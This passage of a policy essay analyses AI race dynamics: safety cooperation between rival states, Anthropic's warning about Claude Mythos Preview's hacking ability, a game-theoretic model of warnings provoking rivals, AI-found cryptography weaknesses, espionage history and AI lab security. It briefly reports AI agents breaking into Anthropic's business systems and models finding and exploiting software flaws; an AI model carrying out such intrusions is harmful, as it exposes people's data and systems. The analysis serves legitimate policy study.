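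The repair is good evidence of conduct because an outsider found the fault and checked the new version. It is weaker evidence that testing prevented harm, because versions with the full safeguards meant for customers had refused the requests throughout.

### What rivals could share

Governments face the same difficulty when they consider joint safety research with a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four risks of such cooperation. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged two areas of research less challenging than two others:

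| Area | What cooperation could leak | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Details of chips and data-centre security | Easier |
| Shared protocols and best practices | Little, if they cover what all sides already know | Easier |
| Shared computing and software | Details of national infrastructure, and tools that also speed up other AI research | Harder |
| Methods for testing models | Ways to get more out of a model, and knowledge of weapons or hacking | Harder |

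The United States shared a safety method with an enemy in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can improve its performance as well as its safety. Testers who check whether a model is dangerous also try to get the best performance they can from it, and a rival could use their techniques to improve its own models. Telling a language model to "think step by step", for instance, greatly improved its results on many tasks.

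Protocols are easy to share largely because they contain what everyone already knows, so a rival may learn little about safety from them. Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation and left its benefits to later research, so their ranking does not show which areas are most worth sharing. They don't advise against cooperating in the two harder areas, parts of which carry less risk. For example, rivals could compare ways of testing the systems that monitor AI models, without testing the models themselves, or work together on tests for false and biased answers. Tests that measure a dangerous ability are harder to share, because a developer trying to build that ability could use them to track progress.

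## Warnings about a danger that also reveal progress

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair their systems before other models could do the same, but the warning also revealed its progress to competitors.

### What the April announcement revealed

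Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) told defenders that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave eleven partner organisations, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, access to the model, with up to $100 million of free use. It published technical details only for flaws that developers had already patched. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would later prove what Anthropic had known without helping attackers in the meantime.

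Competitors learned that the model had found nearly all of these flaws without human steering. They also learned that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, which measures how well AI agents exploit real software flaws, while Anthropic's next-best model scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Mythos Preview also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several popular benchmarks. Anthropic attributed the hacking ability to general skill in coding and reasoning, which suggested to rivals that their own next coding models might acquire it too. Google, a competitor, was also one of the eleven partners, so it could try the model itself.

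The software developer Simon Willison accepted the warning and wrote that the restriction seemed necessary (Willison (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*), while Sam Altman dismissed it as marketing. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found it a step up in a field that was already improving quickly (OODA Loop, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American policy institute IAPS, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already made a marked jump in February. Competitors who followed public models could therefore see where hacking ability was heading, and they mainly learned from the announcement how far ahead Anthropic's unreleased work was.

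Nobody has shown that the warning changed any rival's schedule. A week later, OpenAI expanded a programme, running since February, that gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity work. That may have been a response, but giving defenders more access is different from speeding up research. Ding points out that researchers cannot tell from public records whether OpenAI changed its release plans, and would have to compare its actions with the schedule it already had. Even a clear change would be hard to attribute to the warning, because Anthropic published test scores alongside it and a rival could have reacted to those.

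### When a warning provokes pursuit

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* leaves out the test scores, so that a warning proves a danger and nothing else. The model has two laboratories, A and B, and runs in four steps:

1. A privately learns whether it has reached an important research milestone, and whether its safety tests have produced evidence of a dangerous capability.
2. If A has evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning costs something to prepare, for example to have the evidence independently checked. Without evidence, A cannot warn.
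3. If A warns, defenders take precautions such as patching software. These reduce the chance of an accident that would hurt both laboratories.
4. B sees whether A has warned, then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, which makes the accident more likely.

In Ding's numerical example, speeding up adds 10 to B's payoff if A has reached the milestone, but nothing if A has not. The gain arises because B can still catch up with A and would otherwise lose the market. Speeding up also lowers B's payoff by 3, or by 6 if the danger is real, because B would be rushing into it. After a warning, B therefore expects to gain from speeding up only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that A has reached the milestone.

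In the example, 70% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, compared with 10% of those without one. A warning from a randomly chosen laboratory with a finding would raise B's estimate from 22% to 70%, and B would speed up. If only half of the laboratories with findings were advanced, no warning would provoke pursuit. Ding proves that warnings can provoke pursuit if and only if the share of advanced laboratories among those with findings exceeds the level at which speeding up becomes worthwhile.

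A's warning gives B a reason to slow down, because the danger is real, and a reason to hurry, because A probably has a lead that B can still close.

### Why advanced laboratories stay silent

Pursuit lowers A's payoff by 3 if A is advanced and has a lead to lose, and by 1 if it is not. A weighs this loss against its return from warning, which includes its own lower risk of an accident and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity.

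Suppose the return is 4, preparing the warning costs 3, and B pursues after 60.6% of warnings. The expected cost of pursuit is then about 1.8 for an advanced laboratory and 0.6 for a less advanced one. Although both have the same evidence, the advanced laboratory would lose 0.8 by warning, so it stays silent, while the less advanced one would gain 0.4, so it warns. Preparation costs in the example range from 0 to 12, so most laboratories stay silent whatever their progress, but advanced ones do so more often.

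B knows this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a randomly chosen finding. The 60.6% figure results from each side adjusting to the other. If B always pursued, only 8% of advanced laboratories with findings would warn, against 25% of the others. B would then put the chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory at 44%, too low to make pursuit worthwhile. If B never pursued, a third of each group would warn, the chance would be 70%, and B would want to pursue. When B pursues 60.6% of the time, the chance is exactly 60%, and B gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

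Ding also solves a version in which B doesn't choose at random. Rivals instead differ in how much it costs them to speed up, so some pursue after a warning and others don't. The main results change little.

### Paying for more warnings

A government that wants to hear about more dangers might reward laboratories for reporting them. The table shows the effect of a reward that raises the return from 4 to 7, and the effect of keeping the return at 4 but also letting laboratories use a confidential channel that reaches defenders but not B.

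| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories with a finding that report it | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories with a finding that report it | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance of pursuit after a public warning | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Chance that a public warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

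The changes in risk are small compared with the 3.6% chance of an accident when nobody can give a warning. This is partly because only a fifth of laboratories have a dangerous finding, and most of those don't warn anyone.

Each public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and pursuit raises it by 4. Warnings therefore make the race safer only if B pursues after fewer than 75% of them, which in the example requires a return below 4.95. The race is safest at a return of about 2.5, where B pursues after 37.5% of warnings and the risk falls by 0.039 points. A larger return produces more warnings but also more pursuit, and above 2.5 the extra pursuit raises the risk by more than the extra warnings lower it.

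An official who monitored only the warnings could easily miss the change, because the damage is in B's schedule. At a return of 7, there are more warnings than before, they are just as accurate, and they come from almost the same mix of laboratories. Forcing every laboratory to publish its dangerous findings would be even worse in this example, because B would pursue every time and the risk would rise by 0.2 points.

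### Telling only the defenders

The confidential channel in the table reaches fewer defenders, so a report lowers the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and A's return is 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory that uses this channel gives up 0.25 but avoids a pursuit that would reduce its return by 3. It therefore prefers the confidential channel whenever the chance that a public warning leads to pursuit is above 0.25/3, or 8.3%.

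The confidential channel limits how often B can pursue after a public warning. If B pursued more often, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories that were behind, and B would have no reason to pursue them. In equilibrium, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel. The rest still warn publicly and also benefit, because B now rarely pursues after a public warning. The total reduction in risk is more than six times as large as with public warnings alone.

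A confidential channel is not always enough by itself. In this example, using it alone would reduce the risk by 0.125 points, less than using both channels. If it reached as many defenders as a public warning, using it alone would be the best option and would reduce the risk by 0.2 points. These figures assume that the channel never leaks. A leak would expose an advanced laboratory to the pursuit it was trying to avoid, so laboratories that did not trust the channel would use it less.

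### Why unrewarded warnings lower the risk

Ding proves that if a laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of the shared accident, voluntary warnings always reduce that risk on average, even when they provoke pursuit. The laboratory spends resources preparing the warning and may lose some of its lead, so it warns only if it expects defenders to lower the risk by more than pursuit raises it.

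In the example, A would lose 25 in an accident, so a 3-point cut in its probability is worth 0.75 to A. With no outside reward, B pursues after only 11% of warnings, and the risk falls by 0.020 points. But only about 4% of laboratories with a dangerous finding report it. They warn too rarely because they ignore the benefit to B and to the public, so a modest reward can help.

When the return is this low, there is also a second equilibrium in which nobody warns, because B would treat any warning as proof that its sender was ahead. Ding argues that this equilibrium would be unstable, because laboratories that are behind have less to fear from being pursued and more to gain by warning first.

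The guarantee fails if a warning brings outside rewards, and Altman's complaint about marketing implies that Anthropic had such a reward. The April announcement brought Anthropic publicity, and the company planned to charge its partners for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. But it also gave up general sales of its strongest model, which is a large cost for a company that only wants attention. A mixture of motives means that nobody can infer from Anthropic's willingness to warn that the risk fell, but it does not mean that the warning raised the risk.

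The laboratory must also be exposed to the same accident that pursuit makes more likely. If a warning protects the laboratory's own customers while a faster rival endangers other people, the laboratory may warn even though the total risk rises. It must also judge both effects correctly. A laboratory that overestimates how quickly defenders will act, or doesn't expect its rival to respond, could make things worse despite good intentions. The model also assumes that attackers learn nothing useful from a warning, which is harder to ensure when the danger is a flaw that anyone could look for.

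### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Such a case arose when unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies at first shared this in confidence, and it stayed secret for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, began telling the US government in the summer about unexpectedly fast progress in the mathematics behind encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government systems, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

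Confidential reports could reach the officials, but not everyone who would have to replace the vulnerable cryptography. On 2 December the government disclosed the discoveries publicly. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes two notices from that day. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic, 2026).

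How much AI developers disclosed in 2026 seems to have depended on how quickly defenders could deal with the danger:

| Finding | What defenders had to do | What the developers published |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, April | Patch each program | Details of patched flaws, and fingerprints of many others |
| An attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, July | Nothing urgent, as no system in use was affected | A description of the attack |
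| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use, December | Replace the cryptography wherever it is used | Neither the methods nor the names of the algorithms |

The companies also designed the December statement to reveal little about their progress. They withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, which would have shown who was first and how fast each was moving. By speaking together, they avoided drawing attention to a single leader. Rival companies had warned jointly before, in an August letter predicting that AI cyberattacks would become more numerous and more complicated (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). But a general prediction gives defenders much less to act on than a specific finding.

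Rivals still learned that at least two laboratories had unreleased models capable of such discoveries, and that there were weaknesses to find. According to the statement, the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses, so a searcher could focus on the older methods they will replace. OpenAI had started its own attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem because of a rumour, so a confirmed discovery could well prompt other laboratories to look. There is no evidence so far that any has done so.

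Vagueness also did harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value. But defenders did respond. Google and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said they would move to stronger encryption sooner, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

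### Whether to stop looking

The NSA reportedly asked for a pause in research as well as confidentiality. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was unsure whether all three had complied, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause. According to Reuters, the NSA is also considering security clearances for researchers who do sensitive cryptography work and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. Altman said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

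The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only because experts have tried hard to break it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies that cite her also have an interest in continuing the research, but these interests don't determine whether her argument is sound.

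Ding's model does not settle this dispute, because A already has its evidence when the model begins, whereas a pause prevents the evidence from being found. A pause helps if attackers would otherwise get the evidence mainly from American laboratories, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared Chinese theft of the work. It hurts if attackers would find the weaknesses themselves, because defenders then lose their warning. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses separately within a few months, which favours Goldwasser's view, although both were using some of the world's strongest models and the statement does not say that they found the same weaknesses.

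A further difficulty is that the NSA works on both defence and codebreaking. In the model, everyone who receives a confidential report uses it for defence, but an agency that also breaks codes has a reason to leave some weaknesses unrepaired. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Wheatley, said that outsiders never know which of the agency's two roles takes priority.

Secrecy can at best give defenders time to replace the old cryptography, and that time may be too short. Some experts cited by Wheatley put the best Chinese models about 90 days behind the leading American ones. They are probably further behind unreleased models, and a comparable model might not be enough to repeat the discoveries. But if it were, a laboratory 90 days behind could find the weaknesses before Anthropic and OpenAI had finished protecting even their own systems.

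## Espionage and intelligence about rival programmes

American intelligence officials feared that China would steal the cryptography discoveries, not just replicate them. Spies can change a competitor's beliefs about how far its rival has got, and they can narrow the gap by bringing back the rival's results. Many spying operations do both, but the two can have opposite effects on safety.

### Looking and taking in the basic race

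In Emery-Xu and colleagues' public-information case, each state knows its own capability and its rival's. They use this case to represent a world in which espionage makes secrets impossible to keep. Most spying is more one-sided, and the victim may not suspect it.

The 2013 formulas of Armstrong and colleagues can be extended to one-sided spying. Suppose that enmity is 0.5, and that a competitor that learns its rival's capability can also work out the rival's safety level. The table gives the chance of disaster in two races:

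| What happens | Capabilities of 2.0 and 1.6 | Capabilities of 1.0 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own capability | 0% | 33% |
| The leader secretly learns the laggard's | 0% | 13% |
| The laggard secretly learns the leader's | 40% | 33% |
| Both learn both | 20% | 0% |
| Both learn both, and the laggard steals results that close half the gap | 60% | 40% |

In this model, a leader's secret spying never raises the risk. The leader was going to win anyway, so it uses what it learns only to take as much care as it can without being overtaken. A laggard's secret spying never lowers the risk, because the laggard was going to lose and what it learns matters only if it reveals a way to win by cutting safety. In the first race, both competitors would have taken full precautions if neither knew the other's progress. A laggard that discovers this can win with a safety level just under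 0.6. In the second race, the laggard would have to cut its safety level below 0.07 to win, so it does better to let the leader win.

The bottom row follows from the rule that the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Much of the damage from a theft comes from the leader's reaction, because a leader that discovers or suspects a theft has a reason to hurry. In the first race, if a theft halves the lead and the leader notices, the leader cuts its safety level from 0.8 to 0.4, and the risk is 60%. If the leader doesn't notice, it stays at 0.8 and the thief overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.6, so the risk is 40%.

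Luck makes the effect smaller. Without luck, closing a gap of 0.72 at an enmity of 0.9 raises the risk from 20% to 100%, compared with 21% to 44% in the earlier example with luck.

### When catching up makes a race safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a race can also become safer when the laggard catches up, for example by stealing results. In its model, two states climb through three levels of knowledge, with a fixed chance of moving up in each period. A state can wait or deploy the technology at any time. A weaker version is safer than the most powerful one it knows how to build, but at the third level it has mastered the technology and there is no danger. Both states always know each other's level, so the model covers the effect of stealing results but not of learning a rival's position.

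A laggard at the first level has only one version to deploy and understands it poorly. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, while deploying now gives it a 10% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. It does better to wait if enmity is below about 0.52 and to deploy if enmity is higher. If it reaches the second level, it can deploy something equally powerful with much less danger.

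The effect of catching up on the risk depends on enmity multiplied by how well the laggard's weak version works. When this value is very low, neither state deploys anything until it is safe. In a middle range, the laggard waits while it is behind, but both states deploy once they are level, so catching up raises the risk. When the value is high, the laggard takes the risk of deploying while it is behind, and catching up lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern only when the other quantities meet certain conditions, but their calculations suggest that it holds more generally.

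The 2013 model cannot produce the last result, because in that model a laggard does no harm unless it wins, and extra knowledge never makes the technology safer. Its conclusion that narrow leads are dangerous therefore applies best when only the winner can cause a disaster. If a desperate laggard could also cause one, keeping it behind may be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

This is still a poor argument for tolerating theft. Stafford and colleagues warn that if no one could keep secrets, laggards with no hope of winning could become capable enough to gamble, and leaders might take more risks to use their advantage before it disappeared. Lowering enmity is better, since it never raises the risk in their model.

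Even stealing safety methods can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version of the technology when each such deployment has a 21% chance of disaster. If better safety methods reduce that chance to 16%, both states deploy those versions immediately, and the overall risk rises.

### The race against a German bomb

German chemists had discovered how to split uranium in 1938, and Germany still had leading physicists such as Werner Heisenberg. Many people believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead in building a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In fact its programme stayed small, and the New York Review of Books puts it at about a hundred scientists spread over several cities. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

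Germany and the United States made their main decisions about the atomic bomb within months of each other. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme, which his advisers thought would take three to four years (*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The United States made its major commitment that September. Ord calculates that it spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three (*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022).

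The United States was ahead of Germany but feared it was behind, and in the basic race model, spying is safest when the leader does it. Yet Ord finds that Britain and the United States seem to have spied very little on the German programme before the Normandy landings of June 1944, although they went to great lengths to sabotage its supplies.

Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that Britain had evidence in 1942 that the German bomb work was still experimental, and did not share it. This popular account probably overstates how conclusive the evidence was. The historian Houghton writes in a dissertation on American scientific intelligence that US intelligence believed Germany was well ahead until 1944, when it discovered that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. In a *Book Review Roundtable*, three reviewers of Houghton's later book argue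 that the Americans became confident only once they could reach the German scientists themselves.

An American mission found the decisive documents in Strasbourg in November 1944. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. In a later recollection in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he stressed that this was eight months before the first American test.

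The American project continued after the German threat disappeared, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who resigned then. In the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein explains that the project's purpose had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to building a weapon for first use against Japan. Germany had surrendered before the test in July 1945, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain why the Americans went ahead while some of them still worried about igniting the atmosphere.

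Better information would therefore have mattered much more in the summer of 1942 than in late 1944. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that such information could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, delayed nuclear weapons and left Soviet spies with less to steal. But even a perfect account of Hitler's decision would not have shown that he would stick to it. The article accepts that American scientists were right to press ahead given what they knew. A forum post, *Are you really in a race?*, describes both the project and the American response to the missile gap as sprints based on mistakes about a rival.

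Germany also misjudged its position in the race. When captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg doubted that the bomb had anything to do with atoms, according to a transcript in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Secrecy may have helped, because Germany would have had a reason to hurry if it had known it was behind.

### What Soviet spies learned and took

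The Soviet Union was behind in the race to build an atomic bomb. In September 1941 its spies obtained a summary of Britain's secret research on whether a bomb was possible, and by early 1942 they had reported that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on one. The Soviet Union expanded its programme that year, and again after Hiroshima. Ord explains that governments had hesitated partly because a huge investment might produce nothing, so just knowing that a bomb was feasible was very valuable.

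Soviet spies also took detailed results from the American atomic bomb project, amounting to 10,000 typed pages by one Soviet estimate. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Britain had worked on the American project and had legitimate access to many of its secrets, but did not test a bomb until 1952. Evidently, a country also had to commit enough money and people to use the results it obtained.

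American secrecy also revealed information. In 1940, Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists had vanished from the journals and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. After the war, Soviet readers compared two editions of an official American report and learned from a deleted sentence which problem the censors thought important.

The Soviet atomic test in 1949 came sooner than Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and the presidential science adviser Vannevar Bush had expected, and it set off a wave of fear in the United States (*Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*). In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, although several leading atomic scientists objected. The United States sped up when its lead shrank, as the basic race model predicts. The episode doesn't show that the country also took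 less care, and better warning might just have made it speed up sooner.

### Racing a programme that had ended

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists working on biological weapons later said that fear of American competition had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety. For much of the time they worked on these weapons, the United States had no competing programme. President Nixon ended the development of biological weapons in 1969, and both countries signed the 1972 treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, some of them in closed cities that most maps left out.

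Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were hiding a similar programme. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991, and emigrated to the United States the following year. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the United States had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false information through double agents. It is unclear how many Soviet leaders believed this, since officials in such a large programme had other reasons to keep it going.

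In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials soon suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. (Emery-Xu and colleagues misdate the accident to April 1982 and put the deaths at over 100.)

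Better Soviet intelligence might have removed one justification for the Soviet biological weapons programme. But the United States had already announced that it had ended its own programme, and Soviet officials didn't believe the announcement. It is harder for spies to prove that a rival has no secret laboratory than to prove that it has one, because spies who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Alibek's visits helped because he could inspect the particular sites he had suspected.

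Better Western intelligence about Sverdlovsk could have exposed the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention more than a decade earlier. That might have forced the Soviet Union to stop its biological weapons programme, or persuaded the United States to restart its own.

### Theft in simulated AI races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies, racing towards AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three senior facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

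Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI while the other led in hacking, so the bloc behind in AI could catch up by theft. When this happened on the final turn, the race changed very quickly. Sometimes the blocs attacked each other, sometimes they negotiated, and sometimes both deployed their systems.

In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety. No team took it, even though many players already knew about the risks. A few games included an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat. Teams rarely prioritised audits that might have caught the cheating.

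Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that building up hacking power could be more destabilising than building up military power. They suggest this may be because teams could build up hacking power in private, while everyone saw a military build-up.

The games are better evidence of how theft could upset a race than of how likely it is. The rules made hacking power one of the ways to win, players did not face the real consequences of losing, and the findings come from the facilitators' recollections rather than a count of events. The absence of any delay for safety in the 43 games is harder to dismiss because it is a simple fact, though an invented catastrophe may not frighten players enough to make them stop.

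### Theft and security at AI companies

Public evidence of theft is patchy, because companies may not notice an intrusion and have little reason to publicise one. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its designs from staff discussions. The breach became public only in July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

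In one of two cases that came to light in October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October and accused the engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (*OpenAI employee arrested*, 2026). Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device was better suited to recording discussions of plans and progress than to stealing a model.

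That same month the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*).

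None of these cases shows that a rival has stolen a leading model's weights. They suggest that information about a laboratory's position in the race is easier to obtain than its most valuable results, because more people know it and it is more often kept on ordinary office systems. RAND, an American research institute, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that protecting weights against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

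Ord thinks spying will remain very effective. Key ideas leaked from the wartime atomic bomb project within roughly two months to two years, despite its strict security. If AI leaks at a similar rate, a developer that plans to build a powerful system first and make it safe afterwards may have almost no lead left for the safety work. Ord concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of development. That advice holds under either theory of narrow leads, because safety work that is already finished takes no time when a rival catches up.

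### Deterrence that depends on spying

One prominent proposal for deterrence between states relies partly on spying. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain lasting dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project, first with covert action and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by striking data centres. If all states expect this, the threat should deter them all from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

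A threat to attack a rival's dangerous project works only if the state making it knows that the project exists, where it is, and how soon it will succeed. After an attack, the state must also know whether the project has stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to supply much of this knowledge, and suggest inspections to reduce mistakes.

A rival's progress in AI is hard to observe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two states may disagree about which is ahead. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country could also fake advances in AI fairly easily.

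Even METR, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually see less and would need an answer sooner.

False alarms would be common if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that 1 in 20 large AI projects is close to giving its owner a dominant position, and that an intelligence service flags 90% of those but also 10% of the rest. About two-thirds of the flagged projects would then be harmless, and a state that attacked every flagged project might start a war over a harmless one.

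Supporters of the proposal can reply that deterrence does not require certainty. A government may hold back if it sees even a moderate chance of losing an expensive data centre, and such a large building is hard to hide. This is a fair point about deterring an open programme, but it is a weaker answer to the risk of mistaken attacks. Knowing where a data centre is also does not reveal what the AI inside it can do.

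Theft also weakens the threat of sabotage, because sabotaging the original project does nothing to a copy of the dangerous system that a rival has already stolen. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites some analysts who argue that espionage would make any lead short-lived. If states believed this, they would have less reason to attack a leader, but they would also have to expect close races.

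### What tighter security costs

Better protection against theft would preserve a leader's margin for safety, but it may also keep out the people who check whether the leader uses that margin. When a company tightens secrecy, fewer employees can notice a problem, and the company begins to see outside evaluators as a security risk. Armstrong and colleagues had a related worry about secrecy and trust between competitors.

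The extra risk from evaluators may be small. Suppose everyone with access to a secret has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking it each year. With 500 employees, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 22.1%, and giving ten evaluators access raises it to 22.5%. Limiting access to 100 employees and the same ten evaluators would lower it to about 5%. An evaluator may be a more attractive target than the average employee, but even if each evaluator were ten times as likely to leak, the chance with 100 employees would be only about 10%.

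When an AI company protects its model weights and research methods, it makes it harder for rivals to catch up. Hiding accidents, safety failures and its general pace of progress does little to hold rivals back, but it lets the company escape outside pressure. Soviet secrecy after the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk protected the country's biological weapons programme from criticism as well as from spies. A detailed account of a safety failure can reveal how a system works, but an evaluator can often review the details and publish only the judgement.

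Security that stops foreign spies from stealing an AI model also stops them from learning that a project is less advanced than they feared, which is a further drawback for a state that relies on deterrence. The United States could dismiss the threat of a German bomb only after it had captured the documents and the scientists, and no government can count on such access to a rival's AI laboratory in peacetime.

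## Verifying restraint without exposing capabilities

A government that cannot learn enough from spying can ask a rival to admit inspectors. But inspectors who confirm that the rival has slowed down may also learn how strong it is and how it works. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is why states so seldom agree to limit weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides money.

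### Too little access or too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could secretly arm, and another offers it a better settlement if it does not. The argument has four steps:

1. The first state will keep its promise only if the other is likely enough to catch it cheating. This sets a minimum level of access for inspectors.
2. Access also reveals other things, such as how well a base is defended. If it reveals too much, the inspecting state does better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. This sets a maximum.
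3. If the minimum is above the maximum, no inspection can satisfy both states.
4. A deal is then possible only if the inspecting state can see enough from outside, without inspectors.

An example with invented numbers shows where the minimum comes from. Suppose that a year of secret arming costs a state 1 and has a 20% chance of producing a weapon. Getting the weapon is worth 25 more to the state than losing the deal without it, so the attempt gains it 4 on average. Keeping the deal is worth 10 more than losing it without the weapon, and the deal ends if the attempt succeeds or inspectors discover it. The state will therefore comply only if cheating has at least a 40% chance of ending the deal, so inspectors must discover at least a quarter of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. For a second weapon worth 40 instead of 25, they would have to discover about 63%. If inspectors thorough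 enough to find half would also learn enough to make an attack worthwhile, the states could agree to ban the first weapon but not the second.

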